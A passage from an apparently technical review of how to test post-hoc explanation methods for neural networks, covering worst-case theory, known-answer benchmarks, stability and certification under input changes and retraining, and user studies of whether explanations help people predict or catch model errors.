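The added function is 0 until x1 reaches 0.8, climbs to 0.3 at 0.9, and falls back to 0 at 1. Since it is 0 at both the baseline and the input, its importance score is 0. By linearity, the new network has the same scores as the old one: 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2. But if x1 drops from 1 to 0.95, the old network's output falls from 1.2 to 1.15, while the new network's output rises to 1.3.

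Two extra ReLU units were enough for this. Changing their coefficients from 3 and −6 to −8 and 16 would be worse, because the term would become a dip and the network would reject (0.9, 1, 1) with an output of 0.3. The importance scores for (1, 1, 1) would stay the same, so they cannot show whether a decision is robust.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on trained networks, with tasks such as determining which way to change a feature or whether a feature matters at all near the input. Conclusions based on SHAP and Integrated Gradients were often little better than random guesses, so they advise querying the network directly.

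Direct queries can miss things too. Querying x1 at 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1 would miss the bump, because it lies between 0.8 and 1. Random queries at least give a statistical assurance. If the network behaves differently in 1% of a region, 300 independent random queries have about a 5% chance of missing it. When the network is small enough, a verifier can determine, for instance, whether the output stays at or below 1.2 for every x1 between 0.9 and 1.

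Critics reply that the theorem is about the worst case and is not very surprising. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) summarizes it as showing that a linear model cannot capture a highly nonlinear one. Taimeskhanov and Garreau similarly read it as a result about overly general assumptions. The theorem does not apply to linear networks. If a network is linear and x3 scores 0.2 against a baseline one unit away, its slope in x3 is 0.2 everywhere, so the score correctly predicts the effect of changing x3. Bilodeau and colleagues concede this, but they also prove a result that holds on average.

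*Sum-of-Parts* proves that scores for single features fail even on some very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. In the three-input network, a score of 1 for x1 and x2 together would be more informative than 0.5 for each, since neither adds anything without the other.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives more precise conditions. It starts from the set of functions that a user considers possible. The prediction rules some of them out, and the explanation may rule out more. An explanation counts as informative if, on at least some random samples of other inputs, the remaining functions could produce fewer combinations of decisions than those left after the prediction alone. SHAP fails even this very weak test if the model could be any decision tree, but passes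 if the tree's depth is small enough. Raw slopes fail if the model could be any differentiable function, but pass if its steepness and curvature are tightly limited. These results are for tabular data.

Günther and colleagues stress that their negative results hold for ordinary classes of functions, not just contrived examples. This answers much of the worst-case objection. A particular network may still be simple enough for its scores to be informative, but someone has to show that it is. A proof that the output never changes at a rate above 2.2 would rule out the bump in the example, where the output climbs at a rate of 4 between x1 = 0.8 and x1 = 0.9. Günther and colleagues also suggest that explanations include information about robustness.

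### Testing the methods where the answer is known

Theory doesn't establish how often the methods go wrong on networks that people actually train. The easiest case is an additive model, whose output is a sum of separate terms that anyone can read off. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023) finds, with qualifications, that the methods do not explain even these models well. It attributes the failures to assumptions built into the methods, such as that features are independent, and to settings that need adjusting for each model. A method that fails on additive models is unlikely to do better on ordinary networks, which contain more interactions between features.

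A harder test uses a real network in which certain features provably don't affect the output. *Can I Trust the Explainer?* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2019) uses a network that rates beer reviews in two stages. The first stage selects some of the words, and the second calculates the rating from those words alone. An unselected word could still affect the rating by influencing the selection. For instance, the first stage might select only "very" whenever a review contains "very good", so the selection would still indicate that "good" was there. To exclude such cases, the researchers ran the network again on the selected words alone and kept only the reviews for which it selected all of them again. They also required each review to have at least one clearly relevant word, meaning one whose removal changed the rating by at least 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1.

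The table gives the percentage of reviews for which each method ranked an irrelevant word first and, in brackets, the percentage for which it ranked any irrelevant word above a clearly relevant one. A separate network rated each of the three aspects of the beer.

| Method | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.2 (24) | 14.8 (32) | 2.9 (14) |
| SHAP | 4.7 (17) | 4.2 (14) | 2.7 (9) |
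| L2X | 6.6 (29) | 13.0 (32) | 12.8 (30) |

In one review, the only clearly relevant word for the palate was "gorgeous". LIME and SHAP ranked "mouthfeel" and "lacing" highest, and L2X left "gorgeous" out of its top 13 words. A human judge would probably have accepted "mouthfeel" as a reason, so a plausibility test would have missed the mistake.

Some of these errors may be correct SHAP values. SHAP averages over altered reviews, in which the first stage may select different words, so an irrelevant word can get a score in the same way that "nice" did. Camburu and colleagues acknowledge that their test suits methods like L2X better, because it checks which words the network used for the review in question. But most readers would also take a highlighted word to be one the network used for that review. Only 12% to 23% of the reviews passed both filters and were tested, and the error rates for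 the rest could be higher or lower.

Katakam designs the data, instead of the network, so that the features that matter are known in advance. The benchmark has three tasks, each with 5,000 inputs of 20 features. Only the first five or six features determine the label, and the rest are noise. A method that spread its scores evenly would give the noise features 70% to 75% of the total. The table shows the percentage each method gave them on a network trained for the task.

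| Task | SHAP | Integrated Gradients | LIME | Katakam's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 16 | 25 | 17 | 7 |
| Nonlinear, five relevant features | 41 | 45 | 62 | 24 |
| Interactions between features | 50 | 53 | 63 | 40 |

On the two nonlinear tasks, LIME is not much better than an even spread. But these figures may be unfair to the methods, because a feature that is irrelevant to the label can still be relevant to the network. Katakam added random errors to the labels, and the network still reached 100% accuracy on its training data. It must have memorized some of the errors, and may have used the noise features to do so. If it did, a faithful method should give those features a score. Katakam's method filters out the directions in which the network's slopes are weak across the training data, so it would tend to do well on this measure even if the network used the noise features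 for a particular input. The two-stage beer network avoids this problem because its design guarantees what the network ignored.

### Scrambling the network's weights

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed another kind of test, which needs no known answer. It replaces a network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the importance maps before and after. If a map looks the same afterward, it cannot depend on what the randomized layers had learned. Researchers therefore suggested discarding methods whose maps changed little, such as Guided Backpropagation, which traces the output back through the network and keeps only the positive signals.

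Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that the test is a poor way to rank methods. Pure noise gets close to the best possible score because two unrelated noise patterns have almost no similarity. Methods with noisy maps, such as raw slopes, therefore have an unfair advantage.

Scrambling the upper layers also leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no later layer can, so a faithful map should mark the grass as irrelevant before and after the scrambling. More of the behaviour survives in networks with connections that skip layers. When Binder and colleagues scrambled single layers of one such network, its outputs for 1,000 labels remained clearly correlated with the original ones, so a map that changed completely would have been wrong.

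Binder and colleagues also compared the results with a test that blurs parts of the image in order of importance and records how the output changes. Guided Backpropagation did much better than Integrated Gradients on this test, the reverse of the ranking from scrambled weights. However, blurring produces images unlike any in the training data, which is a weakness of the test. A detail of the scoring can also reverse a result. In work they cite, Integrated Gradients fails the scrambling test if the researchers ignore the signs of the scores and passes if they keep them.

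The scrambling test is still useful for finding broken methods. A map that stays much the same when the outputs change a great deal does not explain those outputs. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that a method works, since a random number generator would pass too.

### When equally accurate models disagree

Even a perfect method explains only the model it ran on, and another model may reach the same decision differently. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four models built from decision trees and one linear model on each of 24 data sets, then compared their SHAP values on the inputs for which all five made the same prediction. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the rank correlation between two models' scores was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order of importance and 0 no relation. The correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree models and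 0.42 between a tree model and the linear one.

The disagreements often involved the features that people look at first. In 76.8% of comparisons, the two models had different features among their top three. For defendants whom both kinds of model rated as likely to reoffend, the most important feature was prior convictions in XGBoost, a widely used tree method, and age in the linear model. On census income data, sex was regularly among the linear model's top three features but not among XGBoost's. An auditor checking for discrimination could therefore reach different conclusions about two models that made the same predictions.

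Thackshanaramana attributes the disagreement to the type of model, since trees can represent interactions between features and a linear formula cannot. The evidence is less clear for neural networks. The correlation was below 0.5 for 49% of the pairs of a neural network and a tree model, but also for 34% of the pairs of neural networks. Much of the disagreement between neural networks and tree models therefore arises from training alone. The models were also only roughly equal in accuracy, averaging from 79% for the linear model to 83% for XGBoost. XGBoost's scores matched perfectly when only the random seed changed, but this is weak support for the explanation because, with default settings, changing the seed produces practically the same XGBoost model.

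The type of model also affects the scores when features are correlated. Caraker and colleagues calculated how unevenly different types divide importance between two features with correlation ρ. Lasso, a linear method that drops unneeded features, may give all the importance to one of them. For boosted trees such as XGBoost, they derived a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²), which is about 5 at a correlation of 0.9, though they adjusted the formula after experiments. In random forests, which average many separately trained trees, the imbalance shrinks as the number of trees grows.

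Thackshanaramana proposes measuring the problem for each input by averaging the rank correlations between all pairs of models. When this average was above 0.7 for four models, the fifth agreed with them 89% of the time, and when it was below 0.5, only 34% of the time. The thresholds come from these 24 data sets and carry no formal guarantee. When the average is low, Thackshanaramana recommends sending the case to a human reviewer and not reporting any single model's explanation as the official reason.

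This recommendation is too broad. Suppose the linear model rated a defendant as high-risk, and its scores correctly ranked age as the most important feature. Those scores accurately explain how the rating was produced, even though XGBoost's scores differ. The defendant has a right to be told about the model that was used, and withholding its explanation would only make the rating harder to contest. But the defendant cannot conclude that age causes reoffending, or that any accurate model would have relied on it. The disagreement between the models may even help the defence, because it shows that the choice of model determined the stated reason.

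A refused loan applicant who follows advice based on one model may be refused again under another. The refusal notice should therefore name the model version that the scores describe. If the applicant wants to know whether a particular change would lead to acceptance, the lender can run that version on the changed application, but must repeat the test on the new model if the version has been replaced when the applicant returns.

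## Checking that the explanation survives small changes

A refused applicant who reapplies with a slightly higher income would expect the refusal notice to give the same reason as before. An explanation that meets such expectations is usually called stable, but researchers use the word in several senses. It can mean that the explanation stays the same when the input changes slightly, that the decision stays the same when further features are added to those in the explanation, or that the explanation stays the same when the developers retrain the model. An explanation can be stable in one sense but not the others, so a specification has to state which sense it uses.

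### When the input changes slightly

Max-sensitivity, the largest change in the explanation E(x) near the input x, measures this kind of instability. With D for the difference between two explanations and one added condition, the formula is

max D(E(x), E(x′)) over all x′ within ε of x for which f(x′) = f(x).

The added condition, f(x′) = f(x), excludes changes that also alter the decision. By 2019, several groups had found that changes too small to see could make an explanation method highlight almost any part of an image while the network's decision stayed the same.

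The three-input network can behave like this too. Suppose its output includes the earlier term h = 3·ReLU(x1 − 0.8) − 6·ReLU(x1 − 0.9), and the explanation is the slope of the output in each feature. At (0.89, 1, 1) the slope in x1 is 4, and at (0.91, 1, 1) it is −2. The network accepts both inputs, with nearly equal scores of 1.36 and 1.38, but the explanations imply opposite effects of increasing x1. The slope jumps because a ReLU unit switches on at x1 = 0.9. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proves that for ReLU networks the largest possible change in the slopes depends only on the weights and the number of such jumps between the two inputs. It therefore recommends weight decay, a training penalty on large weights.

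### Certifying an explanation pixel by pixel

Randomised smoothing replaces a single explanation with a vote over many noisy copies of the input. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, use it to certify importance maps from any method:

1. Make n copies of the image, adding random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value.
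2. Compute the importance map of each copy, and mark the top K% of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant.
3. For each pixel, estimate the probability of each mark. If one of them is more probable than a threshold q, certify the pixel with that mark. Otherwise, abstain.

The certificate holds for every change to the image that is smaller than

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(q),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. R limits the size of the change as a whole, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes, whereas ε limits each feature separately. The formula works because changing the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. In the worst case, a change of size d lowers a probability of q to Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − d/σ). This reaches one half when d equals R, so for any smaller change the pixel's mark still wins the vote.

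The paper's main setting is σ = 0.15 and q = 0.75, which gives R = 0.10. Anani and colleagues used 100 noisy copies and a confidence level of 99.9%. At q = 0.95 they could not certify anything. A pixel whose true probability is only 0.95 would still get the same mark in all 100 copies about 0.6% of the time, so even a unanimous vote does not give 99.9% confidence.

A radius of 0.10 is very small for images with about 150,000 values. Spread evenly, it allows each value to change by 0.00026, which is less than a tenth of one brightness step if the values run from 0 to 1. The certificate applies to the result of the vote, not to the map the method produced for the original image. It also does not cover the network's decision, which could change within the radius while the certified map stays the same.

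Anani and colleagues tested 12 methods on five networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used 100 images that two of the networks had classified with high confidence, so the results may be worse for borderline images. To check whether the certified pixels were in the right place, they also joined four photographs into a square and computed a map for the label of one of them. A random map would put a quarter of its important pixels in the correct photograph.

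For maps computed at the input, RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) combined a high share of certified pixels with good localisation. RISE hides random parts of the image and averages the results. LRP passes the output back through the network and divides it among the units of each layer. Integrated Gradients had almost no certified pixels.

For maps computed at the last layer of the convolutional networks, plain slopes and Guided Backpropagation had the most certified pixels but located the right photograph no better than chance. Their maps were nearly constant grid patterns, which noise hardly affects. In a further test on one network, deleting the pixels these maps marked as important still sharply reduced its confidence. Anani and colleagues suspect that deleting pixels in a grid pattern damages any image, whether or not those pixels mattered. Someone who looked only at certification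 rates and the deletion test would therefore have approved maps that contained almost no information about the photograph.

### The worst change and the typical one

A certificate proves that a change is impossible within a radius. When no certificate is available, testers can search for the worst change or estimate how often a random change does harm. *SAFARI* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) does both for two kinds of failure, one where only the explanation changes and one where only the decision changes. It treats two explanation maps as different if their correlation is below 0.4 and as the same if it is above 0.6.

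A genetic algorithm can search for the worst change by repeatedly combining and mutating the most damaging inputs found so far. It needs only the outputs of the network and the explanation method, so it works for LIME and SHAP as well as for slopes. With 500,000 samples each, the genetic algorithm found a change in the explanation nearly six times as large as random sampling did for digits, and about 70 times as large for small colour photographs. A still larger change may exist, because the search does not guarantee finding the largest one.

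Random changes rarely cause either failure, so estimating the probability by plain sampling would take too long. Subset simulation breaks the rare event into a chain of more common ones. Suppose one change in ten lowers the correlation below 0.9, one in ten of those lowers it below 0.8, and so on. Five steps give a probability of one in 100,000, though each step only involves estimating a one-in-ten chance. In one test on digits, subset simulation took 15,000 samples, while plain sampling would have needed 11 million.

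For the first failure, the table compares the results of ordinary training with those of adversarial training, in which the developers train the network on inputs altered to fool it.

| Images and training | Lowest correlation found | Probability that a random change causes the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary | 0.06 | about 2 in 100 |
| Digits, adversarial | 0.21 | about 4 in 10 trillion |
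| Small photographs, ordinary | 0.02 | about 8 in a billion |
| Small photographs, adversarial | 0.25 | too low to measure |
| Faces, ordinary | 0.08 | about 4 in 10 billion |
| Faces, adversarial | 0.55 | too low to measure |

For the ordinary network on small photographs, a tester could try a million random changes and probably never see a failure, yet an attacker can find a change that makes the new map almost unrelated to the old one. The last column is relevant if the only threat is sensor noise, but the middle column matters more if someone gains from a misleading explanation. By that measure, adversarial training helps only partly, and it also made the networks less accurate.

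No explanation method did best on both failures. Integrated Gradients and DeepLift, which both compare the input with a baseline, were among the best at keeping the map the same when the decision didn't change. Huang and colleagues explain that averaging over several points smooths out sudden changes in slope, but also makes the map more likely to stay the same when the decision does change.

### Training a network to have steadier explanations

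Developers can also change the network so that its explanations vary less. Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, calculate limits on every slope over a whole region of inputs. They pass ranges of values forward through the network and then backward through the calculation of the slopes. An explanation meets their requirement if, for each feature i,

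(largest slope in xᵢ) − (smallest slope in xᵢ) ≤ dᵢ over all inputs within ε of x,

where someone has to choose the limits dᵢ. For the plain three-input network at (1, 1, 1) and a radius of 0.3, every difference is 0, because the ReLU stays on throughout. With the term h added, the slope in x1 ranges from −2 to 4, so the difference is 6.

The calculation takes about as long as four runs of the network. It is sound but not complete, so the true differences may be smaller than the calculated ones. Training can reduce the calculated differences directly, so Wicker and colleagues add the sum of these differences to the training loss. On two medical image sets, only networks trained this way received meaningful certificates, but their accuracy was 5% lower for pictures of skin conditions and 3% lower for chest X-rays. In tests on income and credit data, the researchers certified that small changes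 to a person's record could not push gender into the five most important features.

The penalty reaches zero when the slopes do not vary, which means the network is linear in the region. When Wicker and colleagues took this to the extreme on a toy problem, they got a linear classifier with the same slopes for every input. Its explanation is constant and also faithful, because the training simplified the network itself. But a linear classifier cannot require x1 and x2 to be high together.

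### When more features join the explanation

The second kind of stability concerns the decision. Suppose an explanation picks out the patches of an image that matter most, and the network can recognise the object from these patches alone, with the rest masked. Revealing a little more of the image should not then change the classification. In an example from *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a network recognised a loggerhead sea turtle from the patches that LIME selected, but classified the image as "coral reef" when three more patches were revealed.

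Let x_S be the input with every feature outside the set S masked. The stability rate is

s_r = the share of sets S′ that contain S and at most r further features, for which f(x_S′) = f(x_S).

An explanation is hard-stable at r if adding up to r features to it never changes the decision. Soft stability is the fraction of such additions that leave the decision unchanged, so a hard-stable explanation has a rate of 1. Both differ from the sufficiency that a verifier proves, because they test each added feature only at its true value in the input, while the verifier covers every allowed value.

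The definition compares x_S′ with x_S and not with the full input, so an explanation can be stable even if it leads to a different decision from the full input. For the three-input network at (1, 1, 1), with 0 as the mask, the explanation {x3} gives the masked input (0, 0, 1). This scores 0.2, so the network rejects it. Adding either x1 or x2 to the explanation still leads to rejection, so {x3} is hard-stable at r = 1, but the network accepts the full input. A specification should therefore also require that f(x_S) = f(x).

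Jin and colleagues estimate the rate by sampling. They draw a number k between 0 and r, with probability proportional to the number of ways to add k features. They reveal k hidden features at random, run the network, and repeat this N times. The estimate is the share of runs in which the decision stays the same.

The sample size comes from Hoeffding's inequality. Jin and colleagues write the allowed error as ε, but here it will be η, since ε is the radius. For N independent runs that each either keep the decision or don't, the probability that the estimate is off by η or more is at most

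2·exp(−2Nη²).

To keep this probability at or below δ, the exponent 2Nη² must be at least ln(2/δ), so

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2η²).

For an error of 0.1 at 90% confidence, both η and δ are 0.1. The logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, and dividing it by 0.02 gives 150 runs. The number of features does not appear in the formula, so a large image needs no more runs than a short sentence. Reducing the error to 0.01 at the same confidence, however, would take about 15,000 runs.

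If every run keeps the decision, fewer are enough for a related claim. With

N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − η),

Getting the same decision in all 22 runs establishes, at 90% confidence, that at most 10% of the additions change the decision. Jin and colleagues call this certifying hard stability, but "hard" overstates a guarantee that allows exceptions.

The earlier method, MuS, gives an all-or-nothing guarantee. It runs the network on many randomly masked versions of the input, keeping each feature with probability λ, and averages the outputs. If the two most likely labels then have probabilities p₁ and p₂, adding up to (p₁ − p₂)/(2λ) features cannot change the decision. The difference p₁ − p₂ is at most 1, so at λ = 0.25 the guarantee covers at most two added features. A smaller λ extends the guarantee, which applies only to the averaged network, but makes that network much less accurate.

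Jin and colleagues compared the two methods on 2,000 ImageNet images, each divided into 196 patches, and on about 10,700 tweets. Each explanation consisted of the highest-scoring quarter of the features. Sampling gave useful results even when many patches were added, where MuS gave no guarantee. MuS was competitive only on tweets, when few features were added and masking was very heavy. On images, LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than the gradient-based methods, and all of them beat randomly chosen patches. On tweets, the explanation methods were hard to tell apart. Averaging over lightly masked inputs, with λ at 0.5 or more, often raised the stability rate with little loss of accuracy.

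An explanation can have a high stability rate and still have a serious weakness. With 49 of the 196 patches in the explanation, there are 529,544 ways to add up to three more. If adding one particular patch always changed the decision, only 10,732 of these would include it, and the stability rate would be 98%. A tester whose estimate had an error of 0.1 could not distinguish this from a perfect score. Jin and colleagues accept that a statistical certificate may not be enough where the stakes are high. A tester could then also add each hidden patch on its own, which takes only 147 runs and would find the patch that changes the decision.

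### After retraining

The third kind compares explanations of the same input from models that the same procedure produced. Its instability is

the average of D(E_f(x), E_f′(x)) over pairs of retrained models f and f′.

Before testing whether an explanation survives small changes, a tester has to rule out randomness in the explanation method. LIME and many SHAP implementations draw random samples, so they can give different scores for the same model and input. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) measures this randomness separately by running each method 50 times on each input.

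Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020) proposed an early measure of stability under retraining in *How Good is your Explanation?*. They split the data into five parts and trained five models, leaving out a different part each time. For each image, they compared the explanation from the model that had not seen it with those from the models that had. Their score, MeGe, is 1/(1 + average distance), using only pairs of models that both classified the image correctly. The distance is 1 minus the absolute value of the rank correlation, so it never exceeds 1 and the score should never fall below 0.5. Yet the paper reports scores as low as 0.36, so anyone using the measure should check how it was scaled.

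Fel and colleagues noticed that a method can get a good MeGe score for the wrong reason. Integrated Gradients multiplies its gradients by each pixel's difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, dark areas get scores near zero whatever the model has learned, so the maps of different models look alike.

The paper's other measure, ReCo, is based on the idea that contradictory predictions should have different explanations. It compares pairs in which one model is right and the other wrong with pairs in which both are right, and measures how well a threshold on the distance between a pair's explanations separates the two groups. A score of 1 means perfect separation. For networks trained on small colour photographs, one explanation method scored 0.15 on ordinary networks and 0.90 on networks of similar accuracy whose output can change no faster than their input.

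MeGe and ReCo depend on the model as well as the explanation method. When Fel and colleagues trained networks on data with up to 30% wrong labels, both scores fell but a standard faithfulness score did not. An explanation can therefore be accurate even when the network it describes has learned poorly.

In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) fine-tuned 200 language models for each text-classification task, varying only the random seed. They kept only models of equal accuracy and texts to which all of these models gave the same label. They then correlated each model's explanation with the average explanation of the other models. In the simplest task, where one class of sentences contained the name "John" and the other "James", the explanations agreed almost perfectly.

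They then replaced "James" with random words, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. LRP can only score words that are present, so it could not show that this absence decided the class. Even so, the explanations from a hundred models largely agreed, with a correlation of about 0.7 for this class, whereas random explanations would have had a correlation of about 0. The highest scores tended to go to words at the beginning and end of the sentence and next to the replaced word.

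Caraker and colleagues proved that when features are correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and free of ties. They also surveyed 77 public data sets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. The survey covered only rankings for a whole model, which average over many inputs. Because this averaging cancels some of the variation between models, Caraker and colleagues argue that rankings for single decisions are on average at least as unstable.

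They also propose a test for each pair of features. It divides the average difference between the two importance scores by its standard error over M retrained models, and treats the features as tied if the result is below 1.96. A result of 1.96 or more indicates which feature matters more on average, but a single retrained model may still rank the two the other way round. By their formula, a pair that only just reaches 1.96 with 25 models would swap places in about 35% of retrained models.

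Coarser explanations tend to survive retraining better. In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026), four copies of a network that plans delivery routes agreed on the most important stop only about half the time, but on the most important family of features between 63% and 99% of the time, depending on the design. An operator who retrains often could therefore report groups of features and leave out the exact ranking.

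A refused applicant needs advice that still works after the model is retrained. *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) gives each weight a range to represent plausible future models, and checks whether a counterfactual, an input change that reverses the decision, holds for all of them. The three-input network rejects (0.7, 0.7, 0), and raising x3 to 1 reverses the decision with a score of 0.6. If retraining changes only the weight of x3, the advice holds as long as that weight stays above 0.1. Retraining from a new seed can change every weight by a large amount, so this check is better suited to small updates.

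### When an explanation ought to change

The easiest way to make an explanation stable is to give the same one every time. A method that always highlights the centre of the image gives explanations that don't change with the input, gets a certificate for every pixel and has a perfect MeGe score. It needs no access to the network, so none of these results can be evidence of faithfulness. The set of all features also gets a perfect stability rate, because there are no more features to add.

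Near a decision boundary, a faithful explanation often has to change when the input changes slightly. The three-input network accepts (0.66, 0.66, 1) with a score of 0.52. If features outside a sufficient set may take any value, the only sufficient set for this acceptance is {x1, x2, x3}. The network rejects (0.65, 0.65, 1), which scores exactly 0.5. For this rejection, {x1, x2} is sufficient because no value of x3 can raise the score above 0.5. The explanation of the first decision must therefore include x3, while the second can leave it out, even though the inputs are almost identical.

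Smoothing can hide this kind of detail. In the network with the added term h, the slope in x1 is 4 just below 0.9 and −2 just above it. The average is 1, which is also the slope without h. The smoothed explanation is stable and correctly describes the average over a small neighbourhood, but it hides that the output rises with x1 just below 0.9 and falls just above it. An operator who publishes smoothed explanations should describe them as averages and state the amount of noise.

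Tests that also require the explanation to change, such as ReCo and the check for SAFARI's second failure, are harder to pass with a constant map. But these tests suit only explanations of the decision, not of the score. With a baseline of 0, the SHAP values for the score are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.2 at the accepted input and 0.15, 0.15 and 0.2 at the rejected one. They barely change when the decision does, which is correct because the score has barely changed.

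## Testing whether people can use the explanation

A tester can run every stability check without showing the explanation to anyone, but needs a study with participants to find out whether people understand the explanation or do anything better because of it.

### Estimating approval

Under the human-ranking definition, an explanation is valid if its score from people exceeds 1 − τ. Suppose the score is the share of all intended users who would approve the explanation, and τ is 0.1, so the share must exceed 0.9. A tester asks 100 randomly chosen users, and 93 approve. The 95% confidence interval for the true share, which accounts for sampling variation, runs from about 0.86 to 0.97. Because this interval includes shares below 0.9, the tester has not shown that the explanation meets the requirement.

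With 100 raters, at least 96 would have to approve for the lower end of the interval to exceed 0.9. If approval stays at 93%, the tester needs about 400 raters.

All this effort covers a single explanation. To test an explanation method, the tester might pick ten explanations and ask ten different people about each. The 100 ratings then contain less information, because people tend to agree about which explanations are bad. If m people rate each explanation, and ratings of the same explanation have a correlation of ρ, then n ratings are worth only

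n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

independent ones. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.2, the 100 ratings are worth about 36, and 93% approval gives an interval from about 0.80 to 0.98. The result also applies only to the kind of people the tester asked. Approval from radiologists is no evidence that patients would approve.

### What people think they understand

Estimating approval precisely is of little use if people approve of explanations that don't help them. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared people's ratings of explanations with what they could do with them. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance and recruited 200 graduates in the UK and US. Participants saw curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, according to whether one short stretch held a peak or a valley. The rest of each curve had peaks and valleys of similar size,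 so participants needed a heatmap to find the stretch that determined the class.

One group saw the heatmap in the right place. The researchers moved it sideways for the other three groups, so that it overlapped the true stretch by 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, predicted how the AI would classify 20 more, and then described the rule they thought it used.

| Overlap with the true stretch | Predictions that were right | Participants who named the rule |
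|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would get 50% right. In the group with perfect heatmaps, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. But so did 40% of the group at 70% overlap and 37% of the group at 55%, who could barely predict it. With perfect heatmaps, the correlation between people's ratings and their accuracy ranged from 0.28 to 0.43, depending on the question. With worse heatmaps, it was mostly close to zero. Ratings were therefore least informative for bad explanations, which testers most need to detect.

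### Predicting outputs and spotting errors

The task in this experiment, which researchers call forward simulation, measures only part of what people mean by understanding. Of the 23 participants with perfect heatmaps who got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, only 12 could name the rule. The experiment also had no group without a heatmap, so it measures the harm from a misplaced heatmap but not the benefit of a correct one. It did not settle whether small errors matter either, because the effect of reducing overlap from 100% to 85% could have been anything from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7.

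*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a design in which participants predict a model's answer to a follow-up question, first without its explanation and then with it. The explanation is credited only with the improvement. In counterfactual simulation, a harder task, participants predict what the model would do if a feature changed. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) covers both tasks and reports results that vary greatly with the data. People who reasoned from feature importance predicted the output correctly 49% of the time for mushrooms but about 75% for wines, so success with one data set is weak evidence of success with another.

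Somebody who relies on a model mainly needs to know when it is wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether people could tell, using 125 high-school graduates and hard exam problems in maths, physics and chemistry. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation, but most could not solve the problems themselves. Each saw eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every answer they judged correctly. They were split into groups of 25, and each group saw different material with the answers. The third column below can be calculated from the other two, because half the answers were wrong.

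| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| The full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments create false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But by that definition, false trust was highest in the group with no explanation, at 47%, compared with 41% to 44% in the other groups. The table supports a narrower conclusion, that a one-sided argument made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, while arguments for and against made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

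Even this is uncertain, because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. A study would need nearly 1,000 independent judgments per group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 53% to 47%. Showing that an explanation helps people catch errors will therefore probably require a large trial.

### Finding a faulty rule

The asthma rule in the pneumonia example is harder to catch than a wrong answer because nobody knows in advance what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) reports an early test of this kind. Two hundred participants rated whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some classifiers relied on a cue that the researchers had planted in the training images, and only some participants knew about the cue.

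Without any explanation, the median rating of the faulty classifiers was 4. Participants who saw explanations but did not know about the cue gave them a median of 3, which indicates doubt but not rejection. With one of the three methods, which lists the training images that most influenced a decision, the sound classifiers also got a 3, so the explanations had made people suspicious of sound and faulty classifiers alike. The median for the faulty classifiers fell to 2 only among participants who knew about the cue and had scores from TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a concept chosen by the user affects the output.

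The same paper's tests on X-rays suggest why people struggled. Importance maps marked a planted hospital tag when it was in the picture, but they often marked it even for networks that ignored it. On pictures without the tag, the maps gave little sign that the network depended on it, so a hospital that inspected only those pictures would have missed the problem.

People may also fill the gaps in an explanation themselves. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) describes participants who saw which words had influenced a classifier of fake reviews, but not why. When they couldn't make sense of the words, they either ignored them or invented reasons with no basis in the model. When the researchers added a suggested reason for each word, people examined it more carefully, but tended to accept the reasons that matched their own rules of thumb. That habit would make them less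 likely to accept a true explanation of a surprising rule.

### Deciding better with an explanation

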